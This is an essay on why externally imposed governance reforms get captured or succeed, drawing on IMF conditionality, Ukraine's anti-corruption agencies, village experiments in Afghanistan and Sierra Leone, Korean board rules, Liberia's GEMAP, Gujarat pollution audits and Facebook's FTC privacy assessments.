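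A government's chance of meeting every condition falls quickly as the list grows. If it has a 95 percent chance of meeting any one condition, independent of the others, it has a 60 percent chance of meeting all of a list of ten and a 21 percent chance with thirty. Indonesia's programme in the late 1990s had 117 conditions. At the same odds, its chance of meeting them all would have been about 1 in 400. James Boughton, the IMF's historian, said afterwards that nobody had expected Indonesia to meet them all.

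When every government misses some conditions, a missed condition is no longer evidence of bad faith. A faction can exploit this in a programme with thirty conditions by letting through the twenty-five that barely affect it and blocking the five that would hurt it. The government then looks cooperative, and the lender has to decide whether to stop the whole programme over five conditions.

The data loosely fit this account. Of 668 IMF programmes between 1980 and 2009, 62 percent broke down at some point and about a third never resumed. Some of these interruptions had other causes, such as a change of leader. The share of conditions waived was also slightly higher in programmes with more conditions, rising by about two percentage points with 42 extra conditions. The link was stronger for structural conditions, which require changes to laws, ownership or administration, than for conditions in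 general. By the mid-2000s the IMF was waiving about 30 percent of structural conditions, up from 5 percent in the mid-1980s.

Reinsberg and colleagues did not observe the departments bargaining, so they tested only what their explanation implies, and other explanations imply the same thing. IMF staff might want long lists of conditions because they can decide whether to forgive each one a government misses. The IMF may also demand more of governments it trusts less, though the link survived an attempt to correct for this.

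The same problem arises among lenders. Svensson reports that the median aid recipient had 23 official donors in 2000, and that Tanzania had to write some 2,000 reports a year for them. Donors also hired away the most capable civil servants, sometimes at ten times their government salary. Each donor benefited from its hires, but few considered the effect on the ministries that lost them.

### Which programmes succeed

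Collier summarises a study of 220 reform programmes by David Dollar and Jakob Svensson (2000), which found that success was related to domestic political factors, such as how long the government had been in power, and unrelated to what donors did. He adds that close studies of ten African reform efforts found no case in which an offer of aid in return for reform had started a lasting reform.

The finding about donors is hard to interpret because the World Bank may send extra staff to the countries where it expects trouble. Programmes there might fail as often as the rest even if the extra staff help, which would make it look as if they made no difference. This is less of a problem for the finding about domestic politics, since lenders do not decide how long a government has been in power. But the comparison still leaves out the governments that lenders turned down.

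The model suggests why outside money would seldom decide whether a government reforms. A government that gains from a reform will carry it out without a loan. In the example, a government that would lose more than 27.5 will fake the reform even when offered a loan. A loan produces real reform only when the insiders' loss is between 0 and 27.5. *Why reforms fail*, a VoxEU article about African agriculture, similarly concludes that reforms tended to last where they did not threaten powerful groups with large losses of income.

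Collier found a use for conditions once a government had begun to reform, provided the government had chosen the key ones itself. It could show its own officials which changes mattered most by committing to two or three vital ones, but a long list made those priorities unclear.

### Conditions that weaken the state

Some conditions may leave a government less able to carry out any reform. *The World System and the Hollowing-Out of State Capacity* (Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and colleagues, 2018) covers developing countries between 1985 and 2014 and uses a commercial risk-rating firm's scores for the quality of their bureaucracies. Each structural condition in an IMF programme lowered the score by about 1.24 points out of 100, and conditions requiring privatisation lowered it the most. Numerical targets, such as those for debt and inflation, had no significant effect, and neither did IMF programmes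 taken as a whole.

When outsiders impose reforms, pay cuts and job insecurity may drive out capable officials. Businesses about to lose subsidies or protection may also lobby the remaining officials harder, which would make the bureaucracy more likely to serve special interests. If so, a condition intended to remove rents can strengthen the groups that benefit from them.

The IMF may impose more structural conditions on countries whose bureaucracies are already weak or getting worse, which could explain why the two go together. Reinsberg and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting each country's conditions from the number it usually received and from how many countries the IMF was lending to at the time. The IMF tends to demand more when it has many borrowers, whatever the state of any one country's civil service. But a world recession, which sends many countries to the IMF at once,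 might also do the most harm to the bureaucracies of countries that usually get many conditions. The method assumes this doesn't happen, and nobody can fully test that assumption.

The estimate is also imprecise, passing only a loose test of statistical significance in four of the five versions of the analysis. The scores reflect outsiders' opinions, which may worsen when a country is in the news for a crisis. A survey of firms offers some support, since more of them reported bribery where programmes had more structural conditions, but it covered only 43 countries. The damage is plausible, but its size is uncertain. It would also make enforcement harder, because a finance ministry that has lost its best accountants would struggle to show a lender how the money was spent.

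## When capture succeeds and when it fails

Lenders and foreign governments seldom punish compliance that exists only on paper, yet some of the reforms they impose take hold. Five conditions may help explain which ones: whether the outside party has allies inside, whether the new body has clear authority, how long the reform has had to work, whether outsiders can check the rules, and whether they can block decisions themselves. Researchers have run randomised experiments on only two of these, authority and time. They ran them in villages, because lenders do not assign reforms to national governments at random. The evidence on the other three comes from comparisons between companies or countries and from case histories, in which several conditions usually changed at once.

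### Allies inside

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. A government negotiates with foreigners at one table and with its own ministries, parties and lobbies at another. It can keep only agreements that enough people at home will support, a set Putnam called its win-set.

Putnam's main example was the 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In Putnam's account, none of the three would have acted without the negotiations. But each government contained a faction that already wanted the measure for domestic reasons, and the foreign demand helped that faction win.

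A loan offer from the bank changes the result only where the managers who want reform are already close to a majority. Suppose nine managers at the electricity company vote on whether to accept an honest board. Three want one, four oppose it because they profit from the contracts, and two don't care and follow the chief executive, who opposes it. The reform loses by six votes to three. If the bank offers a loan that the two indifferent managers need for their departments, they switch sides and the reform wins by five to four. At another company, where only one of the nine managers wants an honest board and six oppose it, the same loan moves two votes and the reform still loses by six to three.

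Leonard Schoppa tested this idea by studying American pressure on Japan in *Two-Level Games and Bargaining Outcomes* (1993). In the Structural Impediments Initiative talks of 1989 and 1990, the United States asked Japan to change a range of domestic economic policies. Japan agreed to spend far more on public works and loosened a law that had let small shopkeepers delay the opening of large stores for years. It conceded much less on the close ties among companies in the same business group.

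Schoppa argues that the successful demands worked because they had support in Japan that the usual policymakers had ignored. Large retailers and many consumers wanted more large stores, and many politicians wanted more public works. American pressure put these issues on the national agenda and brought those people into the decision. Hardly anyone with influence wanted to break up the business groups. The comparison is unusually informative because the same outside party was pressing the same government at the same time. However, it covers only a few issues, and hidden support for a reform is easier to find after the reform has happened.

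A larger body of evidence concerns the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that publishes the standards a poor country must meet to qualify for its grants. For *Brokering Development Policy Change*, Parks (2013) assembled more than 14,000 observations of whether governments changed particular policies to qualify, and surveyed 640 policymakers and practitioners in 100 countries. He argues that governments were more likely to adopt and carry out such reforms when the team in charge had enough autonomy to disrupt existing arrangements and enough ties to the country's political establishment to overcome opposition. Foreign-trained economists whom no minister listens to have the autonomy but lack the ties. Parks helped set up the agency, and he acknowledges that he cannot rule out that this coloured his views.

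In *Beyond Magic Bullets in Governance Reform*, De Gramont (2014) similarly concludes from case studies that individual champions of reform usually fail without allies in government and civil society. Outsiders also misjudge who their allies are. Chandrababu Naidu, chief minister of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, impressed donors by reforming urban water management and putting government services online while strengthening his patronage network in the countryside.

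An ally may also want the reform for the wrong reasons. Bolkvadze (2017), in *Governing the Grey Zone*, studied reforms that the European Union promoted in Georgia and Moldova. A dominant party could use these reforms to win popularity and sideline its opponents. When several parties shared power, none could do this, but politicians used badly run institutions, and sometimes the aid itself, to make money. Outsiders who find a powerful ally may therefore help a faction capture the reform.

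### Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies

Ukraine set up its National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) in 2014, when it badly needed foreign money after a revolution and Russia's first invasion. The IMF made an independent anti-corruption agency a condition of its lending, and the European Union wanted the bureau and a specialised prosecutor in place before it let Ukrainians visit without visas. NABU investigates corruption among senior officials, and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) supervises its investigations and takes the cases to court. A separate High Anti-Corruption Court, which the IMF also demanded, has tried these cases since 2019. Together, the three bodies let a case against a powerful person bypass the ordinary police, prosecutors and judges.

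In July 2025 the Prosecutor General's Office, the Security Service (SBU) and another investigative agency searched many of NABU's staff and arrested some of them. The SBU also inspected, without notice, how NABU and SAPO handled secret information. Shortly afterwards, according to the European Commission's 2025 report on Ukraine, parliament removed important safeguards of NABU's and SAPO's independence and put their operational work under the Prosecutor General, a political appointee. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law on 22 July, the day it passed.

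Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities, despite the war and martial law, and European governments objected. Within days, Zelensky sent parliament a bill to restore the agencies' independence, and it became law on 31 July. The Commission later judged that the first law would have "severely weakened" the fight against corruption, as Interfax-Ukraine reported, but the Commission did not class the episode as a reversal of reform. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU report on Ukraine* (2025), the speed of the correction impressed European officials.

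If the July law had lasted, it would have come close to a textbook capture. It kept the agencies but took away the independence that outsiders had demanded. The president and his party in parliament, who run the state, chose which part to remove. It is harder to show that they did so to protect themselves. The SBU said it was countering Russian influence inside NABU, but one of the detectives it arrested, Ruslan Mahamedrasulov, had been working on a case against the state nuclear power company, Energoatom. A court later released him and the other detained detective and closed the case, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies probe possible SBU role in high-profile case*. That weakens the official explanation but does not prove that the president and his party were protecting themselves.

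NABU and SAPO made the Energoatom case public on 10 November 2025. They alleged that the company's contractors had paid kickbacks of 10 to 15 percent of contract value, and that an office in central Kyiv had laundered about $100 million. The investigation involved people close to the president, as Interia recounts in *Afera na szczytach władzy w Ukrainie*. Tymur Mindich, a co-owner of the television studio where Zelensky had worked before entering politics, left for Israel. Andriy Yermak, who ran the president's office, resigned the same month, and investigators later named him as a suspect in laundering 460 million hryvnias, a little over $10 million.

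NABU finished investigating the main case a year later, and by then its estimate had risen to more than $111 million and €12 million. The suspects include a former deputy prime minister and a former energy minister. They deny wrongdoing, as does Yermak, according to Fakti.bg's *Corruption scandal in Ukraine*, which cites Reuters and the Ukrainian agency Ukrinform.

The agencies kept up the pace in the first half of 2026, naming 107 suspects and sending 106 people to trial, including four members of parliament (*107 suspects and UAH 1.18bn for state*, 2026). In September they alleged that people in the Prosecutor General's Office had sold protection to fraudulent call centres. On 14 September the Prosecutor General, Ruslan Kravchenko, made a move against NABU's director, and the European Commission responded by again calling for prosecutors general to be chosen competitively (NV, *Brussels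 reminds Ukraine to introduce competitive selection for prosecutor general*, 2026). Kravchenko fled the country the same day (Sukhov, *Ukraine's prosecution service gets a low-profile boss amid high-profile scandals*, 2026). When NABU widened the case in early November, prosecutors had charged one of his subordinates but not him. If the July 2025 law had stood, NABU would have been under Kravchenko's authority while it investigated his office.

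On 4 November 2026 NABU searched the premises of senior SBU officials in the same case. NABU said that one official threatened to use a firearm and that SBU special forces arrived during the search. The SBU said it was cooperating. On 20 November the heads of NABU and SAPO told journalists that they faced a coordinated media attack, and that SBU pressure on their staff "had never stopped". Some officials under scrutiny had accused the agencies of trying to push Ukraine into a bad peace deal with Russia. NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, said only public trust protected his agency, as reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign*.

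The pressure may have had some effect. A group of Ukrainian civil society organisations wrote a 2026 "shadow report" for the European Commission, summarised by European Pravda in *Что должен сделать Киев для выполнения требований ЕС в антикоре* (2026). They found no new direct attack on the agencies' independence over the previous year, but considered the harassment of NABU staff systematic. They also cited SAPO's head, who said some detectives had grown more cautious in cases involving the SBU or high officials. They still concluded that the agencies and the anti-corruption court had achieved more in 2025 than the year before.

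The Commission's report, published on 4 November 2026, raised Ukraine's rating on corruption. It mainly credited NABU, SAPO and the court for continuing their work. European Pravda, in *ЕС повысил оценку прогресса Украины в антикоррупции* (2026), concluded that Ukraine had progressed in spite of its government. New legislation had largely stalled. In December 2025 the EU and Ukraine had agreed a ten-point rule-of-law plan, to be finished by the end of 2026. The European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Ukraine* (2026), a resolution passed in July, cites an estimate by think tanks that Ukraine had carried out about 15 percent of the plan. In November the Commission said most of the plan was still unfinished and found that Ukraine had adopted no law that significantly improved its anti-corruption rules, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU says Ukraine must speed up rule of law reforms*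 (2026). A joint task force set up in October is supposed to get the missing laws passed within about four months.

Allies inside Ukraine saved an institution that already existed but could not get parliament to create the next one. This may be because people will march to defend detectives whose cases they have read about, but not for a better procedure for appointing prosecutors. It is also easier for an outside party to object to a bad law than to get parliament to pass a series of good ones. Nobody can say whether the protesters or the foreign governments mattered more in July 2025, because they acted in the same week. Ukraine also depended unusually heavily on European money and weapons, so the same allies might have lost in a country that needed less from abroad.

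### Clear authority

An imposed reform often creates a new body without abolishing the old one. Insiders can then keep using the old one or let the two interfere with each other. An experiment in Afghanistan shows how much this can matter.

The Afghan government's National Solidarity Programme, funded by foreign donors, offered each village a grant of $200 per household, up to $60,000. In return, the village had to elect a council by secret ballot, with equal numbers of men and women, to choose and manage projects. Village elders, religious leaders and headmen had previously made such decisions, and they stayed in place under the programme. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov arranged for a lottery among 500 villages in ten districts to choose 250 that would enter the programme from 2007, ahead of the other 250. Because the selection was random, later differences between the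 two groups should be due to the programme rather than to which villages wanted it.

In 2011 all 500 villages received wheat to give to needy families. *Do Elected Councils Improve Governance Outcomes?* uses this distribution to compare how different leaders handled the same task. The instructions put the council in charge in some of the villages with elected councils, and in the others left the task to village leaders without saying which ones.

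Where an elected council managed the wheat, more of it reached the intended recipients than in villages without a council. But creating a council without putting it in charge made things worse. Leaders in those villages embezzled more and consulted fewer people than in villages that had only customary leaders. Beath and his colleagues attribute this to overlapping mandates. When two sets of leaders can both claim to be in charge, each can take a share and villagers don't know whom to blame.

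This experiment is the best evidence for any of the five conditions because villages were assigned councils at random. But the wheat was delivered only once, and a council that handles one delivery well may still govern badly over several years. In their wider evaluation of the programme, the researchers found that the councils had little lasting effect on who ran the villages, and that villagers became less satisfied with their leaders. The theft also can't be attributed to the elders alone, since council members may have taken part. So the experiment supports giving a new body clear authority, but it does not prove that the old leaders captured the programme.

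Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies, NABU and SAPO, have clear authority over most of their cases, but there are gaps. In its 2025 report, the European Commission asked Ukraine to extend NABU's jurisdiction to all high-risk posts, including the leadership of the president's office. It also asked Ukraine to let the head of SAPO open investigations of members of parliament without the Prosecutor General's permission. A faction allied with the Prosecutor General can use the permission requirement to block investigations without abolishing either agency. According to TVN24's *Komisja Europejska stawia warunki Ukrainie*, the Commission was still asking Ukraine to remove the requirement in November 2026.

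Clear authority can also make a body worth attacking. FIFA's governance committee had the power to bar candidates and used it against a powerful official. Two months later, FIFA removed the committee's chair. The wheat experiment could not detect this danger because it covered a single delivery, which gave the elders little time to retaliate.

### Time

A reform that fails at first may succeed later, but researchers can rarely return to the same places after many years to check.

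Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel studied such a reform in Sierra Leone, where chiefs and elders had long dominated village decisions. After the civil war, a donor-funded project called GoBifo, which means "move forward" in Krio, tried to make local government more open. It helped villages set up development committees, gave each village about $4,700 for projects, and sent facilitators who spent months encouraging women and young people to take part. The researchers chose 236 villages in two districts, and a lottery assigned half of them to the project, which ran from 2005 to 2009.

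Researchers tested whether village meetings had become more open by observing them, rather than relying on villagers' answers. At the end of the project, they offered every village a small choice, such as salt or batteries, and watched the meeting at which villagers decided. They also gave each village a tarpaulin and later checked whether anyone had put it to public use. *Reshaping Institutions* (2012) reports that villages in the project had better public facilities and more trade than other villages. But women and young people had no more say in decisions, and villagers were no better at organising themselves to act together.

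Casey and her colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before looking at the data. They measured several hundred outcomes, so some would differ between the two groups by chance, and they showed that they could have picked results to support either a very favorable conclusion or a very unfavorable one. Their advance plan makes the finding of no effect on institutions much more convincing.

They returned with Maarten Voors eleven years after the project began. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023) reports that the gains in public facilities and trade had lasted and that the project now showed modest positive effects on institutions. One explanation is that people slowly began to practice what they had first adopted only in form, as happened in the post-communist agency whose new recruits believed in its budgeting rules. Another is that villagers with a better market and a working school have more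 reason to hold meetings. The experiment shows that the project caused the change but not how.

The null result also differs from capture. Villagers finished the projects, and the money largely achieved what donors had intended, while the chiefs kept their authority. The chiefs may have had no reason to obstruct the committees because they did not fear them, so the experiment provides little evidence of what they would have done if the committees had threatened their income.

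Time can also help the reform's opponents. Parliament curbed NABU's independence more than ten years after creating it, when its investigators had become a threat. Over those years, the agency had gained more defenders and more enemies. Judging by Sierra Leone, outsiders who expect a reform to change who makes decisions within four years will probably be disappointed, but waiting longer will not be enough if a faction has much to lose.

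### Rules that outsiders can check

Insiders often satisfy only the rules that outsiders can easily check. Evidence from South Korea suggests that how much good these rules do depends on what they change.

In November 1997 South Korea ran short of foreign currency and turned to the IMF. The IMF and the World Bank attached conditions on corporate governance to their loans, because many people blamed the crisis partly on the chaebol, business groups whose controlling families could move money between companies at other shareholders' expense. The boards that should have stopped them consisted of the companies' own managers. From 1998 listed companies had to fill a quarter of their board seats with outside directors. A law passed in 1999 required companies with assets above 2 trillion won, then a little under $2 billion, to fill at least half of their seats with outsiders and set up an audit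 committee with an outside majority.

Bernard Black and Woochan Kim used that threshold in *The Effect of Board Structure on Firm Value* (2012). Companies just above it should differ little from those just below it, apart from the law, so the law would probably explain any gap that opened between their share prices. When investors learned of the reform in 1999, the share prices of large companies rose substantially compared with those of mid-sized companies. In a 2015 study with Hasung Jang and Kyung-Suh Park, Black and Kim found signs that the large companies had become more valuable because insiders were less able to enrich themselves through deals with related companies.

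This comes close to an experiment, but company size was not assigned at random. Few companies were close to the threshold, so the comparison also relies on companies further from it, and other reforms after the crisis may have affected the biggest companies most. Share prices also reflect what investors expected. American investors had welcomed incentive plans that companies never used, so a price jump when a reform is announced is weaker evidence that it worked than a fall in self-dealing.

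An American company could adopt an incentive plan and make no grants under it, but a Korean company that appointed directors had to give them votes. Both steps were easy to check, but only appointing directors gave anyone new power. A controlling family could still choose friendly outsiders, as the electricity company's chief executive did, and many probably did. Korea's competition regulator has repeatedly found that the boards of the largest business groups approve more than 99 percent of the items they consider. That figure doesn't prove that outside directors are useless, because managers may withdraw proposals they expect to lose, but it does mean that investigators have to look beyond how many seats outsiders hold.

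Ukraine's appointment of judges is another case where a countable requirement mattered. Parliament had made room for 25 more judges on the High Anti-Corruption Court, but only two of the first 140 candidates passed the selection. The EU made filling the court a condition of payment under its main aid programme for Ukraine. Fakti.bg's *New corruption scandal in Kiev, Zelensky* (2026) reports that Zelensky appointed 16 judges in August 2026, more than a year late and a few weeks before the final deadline, and that the appointments released between €250 million and €300 million. The EU could check compliance by counting the judges, and each appointment gave the court another judge able to convict.

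The ten-point plan shows that checking compliance is not enough. Think tanks found that Ukraine had carried out 15 percent of it, and the EU can see that parliament has not changed how it appoints the Prosecutor General. But the EU's main sanction is to delay membership that is still years away, while the people whose influence over prosecutions is at stake would lose it as soon as the reform took effect.

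### Outsiders with a veto

Some outside parties have insisted on approving decisions themselves. A lender that must countersign payments can prevent theft instead of having to decide later whether to punish anyone.

After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, audits suggested that members of the transitional government were stealing on a large scale. In September 2005, donors pressed the government to accept the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program, or GEMAP. Liberian managers then needed a foreign expert's signature to make large payments at the central bank, several government departments and agencies, and state enterprises that included the port, the airport and the oil refining company.

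Government revenue rose from roughly $85 million in the 2005–06 financial year to more than $200 million two years later, and the state enterprises kept better accounts. In 2010 Liberia qualified for relief from about $4.6 billion of debt, which required it to show that it could manage public money. But much else had changed by then. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former World Bank official who wanted financial reform, became president in January 2006. The economy was recovering from war, and the UN lifted its bans on timber and diamond exports. There is no similar country without foreign co-signatories to compare Liberia with over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from their veto.

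The foreign experts left as the programme wound down in 2009 and 2010. Liberia kept some of what they had helped to introduce, including new financial procedures, but the controls proved weaker without them. In 2019 Kroll, a firm hired by the American government to investigate, reported that the central bank had ordered billions of Liberian dollars in new banknotes without the legislature's approval. A foreign expert had once co-signed decisions at that bank. One scandal almost a decade later is not enough to conclude that GEMAP failed, but it shows that a veto protects decisions only while somebody is there to use it.

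Insiders may also be able to escape a reform when they no longer need the lender that required it. When the World Bank helped to finance an oil pipeline in Chad, the government accepted a law that reserved most of the oil money for uses such as health and education, and a committee that included civil society had to approve the spending. In 2006, after the oil had started flowing, Chad loosened the law. The Bank suspended its loans and then reached a new agreement with the government, but rising oil income allowed Chad to repay the money early in 2008, and the arrangement ended.

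A less intrusive version gives outsiders a say in appointments. Foreign-nominated experts can in effect block candidates for Ukraine's anti-corruption court whose integrity they doubt, which helps explain why so few passed the first time. The experts don't decide cases, so the state keeps control of its own decisions, and an honest judge stays in office after the experts leave. But this power depends on a law that parliament can let lapse. In June 2025, foreign experts lost their role in selecting the body that vets ordinary judges, and in November 2026 the Commission was still complaining of resistance to involving such experts in nominating judges.

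The commission that chooses SAPO's leaders has both foreign and Ukrainian members, and the Prosecutor General appoints some of the Ukrainians. In late 2025 only two of the Council of Prosecutors' candidates were left for three seats, and he gave the third to a lawyer, Oleksiy Shevchuk. The law did not require an integrity check for him, according to UNN's *Office of the Prosecutor General explained how the Competition Commission*. In September 2026 five of the six members asked for Shevchuk's removal after he spoke on the commission's behalf without agreement and threatened colleagues at a meeting. Shevchuk accused NABU's director of interfering. The Prosecutor General dismissed Shevchuk, as Dovhaniuk reports in *Threatened commission members and accused NABU of interference*. The selection could continue because the commission needs only four members to decide, according to the Ukrainian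 branch of Transparency International. A veto over appointments is weaker if insiders choose some of the people who hold it, though here the other members were able to protect the process.

### The conditions compared

Only the findings on clear authority and time rest on randomised experiments, and both apply most directly to villages. The finding on checkable rules rests mainly on a comparison of Korean companies on either side of a legal threshold. The evidence on allies comes from cases and statistical comparisons between governments, and the evidence on vetoes comes only from cases.

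| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Counter-example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies inside | Makes real reform likelier and helps to defend existing institutions | Moderate: several cases and one large data set agree, but nobody assigned allies at random | In Georgia, a dominant party could use EU-backed reforms to sideline its opponents |
| Clear authority | Improves how a new body performs; unclear authority can make matters worse than no reform | Strong for Afghan villages, untested by experiment in national government | FIFA's governance committee used its authority and lost its head |
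| Time | No effect on village institutions after four years, a modest improvement after eleven | Moderate: one randomised study with a long follow-up | Ukraine's parliament curbed NABU's independence more than ten years after creating it |
| Rules that outsiders can check | Helps when complying with the rule transfers real power | Moderate: a legal threshold in Korea, supported by the appointment of judges in Ukraine | Ukraine had carried out only about 15 percent of a plan that outsiders could easily monitor |
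| Outsiders with a veto | Probably reduces misuse while the outsiders stay | Weak: a few cases in which much else changed | Chad repaid its lender early and ended the controls on its oil money |

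## Third-party checks on private companies

Liberia's donors could put a foreign expert next to the official who signed the payments. A regulator that watches thousands of companies cannot do that, so it may order each company to let an assessor in. Most assessors have no power to block a decision and can only write a report. Insiders who control what goes into the report, or what happens to it afterwards, can therefore accept the requirement without much risk. Five questions help to show how much control they have:

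1. Who chooses the assessor?
2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the questions the assessor has to answer?
4. Who sees the result?
5. What follows a bad one?

Suppose the bank requires the electricity company to have its contracts checked every year. The managers hire an accountant and ask her to confirm that every contract file contains three bids. She can do this honestly and never notice that the suppliers take turns winning. If the bank chose and paid her but left her task unchanged, she would still only count bids. Changing one part of the arrangement may achieve little, which also makes it hard to learn from real schemes which part matters most.

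### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The court included several safeguards, but the plants still chose and paid their own auditors. The safeguards required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred audit firms from checking the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed false reports.

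Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report an experiment that they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants they found eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put about half of them into a treatment group, for which the researchers changed four things:

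- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, about $900, from a central pool.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

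To work out the accuracy pay, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

Biochemical oxygen demand, for example, measures how much oxygen the waste in water uses up. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but back-checks found an average of 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 28 at an average plant would score (28 − 191) / 203, or about −0.8. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then took the mean of the two. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

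Near the end of the second year, the colleges measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but these back-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors had also reported 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found only 19 percent.

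The back-checks did not show the same bunching just under the limit. They would have if the bunching had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or the regulator setting the limit at a level most plants already met. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, presumably because inventing a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one. The prices fit this explanation. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000.

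Across all pollutants, auditors reported that nearly 85 percent of readings at these plants were within the limit, but only 56 percent of back-check readings were. This gap of 29 percentage points, the rate of false reports, was 23 points smaller in the treatment group, a reduction of about 80 percent. Some false reporting remained, since treatment auditors still reported 39 percent of chimney readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

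Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants where they worked under the new terms, so the improvement did not come from better auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall; the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator was most likely to punish them severely. It sent closure notices or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of those against plants at up to one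 and a half times the limit.

The size of the fall is uncertain. A few control plants with extremely high readings raise the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped. The new terms also did nothing about plants that filed no audit, roughly three in ten in both groups. The experiment lasted only two years, which gave plants little time to start bribing the people who did the back-checks.

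#### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment measured only the combined effect of its parts. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor with a flat fee and no back-checks could keep the fee and also take a bribe. With back-checks alone, a plant could still hire an auditor known for leniency.

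Accuracy pay was the only part of the treatment that started later, in the second year. Reported pollution had been falling in the treatment group, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. Higher fees probably did little by themselves, because treatment auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant but measuring honestly cost them about 26,000 more.

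#### From experiment to policy

The regulator adopted the idea. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one, the regulator's leaders approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012, and the revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, describes the expansion but gives no figures for how well it has worked. Its summary of the experiment is also more favourable than the original, since it credits the audits with cutting air pollution as well as water pollution.

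In August 2025 India introduced national rules for environmental audits that also assign projects to auditors at random and ban auditors with ties to the project. The rules are weaker on what happens after the audit. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, written by two law students for Law and Other Things, objects that this makes the auditor's role only advisory and that no one is required to publish the reports. The officer's review could work like a back-check, but it also means that a polluter who can influence the officer no longer needs to influence the auditor, and without publication few people would notice.

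### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. In 2011 Facebook settled an FTC complaint that it had deceived users about who could get their information. The resulting order became final in 2012 and required a "comprehensive privacy program". According to PwC (2018), Facebook also had to obtain an initial assessment and then one every two years from a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional". Facebook chose PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do such oversight "on the cheap".

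In its third assessment, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. In March 2018 newspapers revealed how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on Facebook users through a personality quiz. The quiz app collected information about the people who took it and their friends, who had never used it. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that requested the assessments under freedom of information law, points out that PwC gave its favourable verdict after the data of 87 million users had been harvested.

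Facebook knew about the harvesting for most of that period, because The Guardian had reported on it in December 2015. The public version of the assessment does not show whether Facebook told PwC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). More than half of the assessment's 54 pages were completely blacked out in that version. Telling PwC might not have changed the verdict, because Facebook had designed its platform to let apps collect data on users' friends. A control could work as Facebook intended and still let that data leave.

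MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that the first assessment, in 2013, contained a caveat about phone and device makers, some of which could retrieve data about users' friends. The FTC had that document five years before the arrangements became a public controversy and could have followed up on the caveat, so it shares responsibility for the failure with PwC.

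#### Assessments built on management's word

*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains how an assessor could follow professional standards and still find so little. Megan Gray is a lawyer who had worked at the FTC and later joined DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. She examined the redacted assessments of Facebook and Google, which was under an order similar to Facebook's.

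Both companies had chosen an attestation, in which management writes down claims about its controls, called assertions, and an assessor looks for evidence that they are true. For instance, if management asserts that it trains its staff in privacy, the assessor can confirm that a course exists. Management also picks the criteria. The accountants' professional body had published detailed privacy principles that the companies could have used, but both used their own lists. Google's list had seven points, including that the company had a written privacy programme, employed people to work on it and adjusted it as needed.

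Gray uses a security expert's example to show what such a check misses. An assessor of this kind asks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a tester would try to set up an account with a weak one. She adds that words like "testing" sound more demanding than they are, because under professional rules a test can consist of asking an employee whether the assertion is true.

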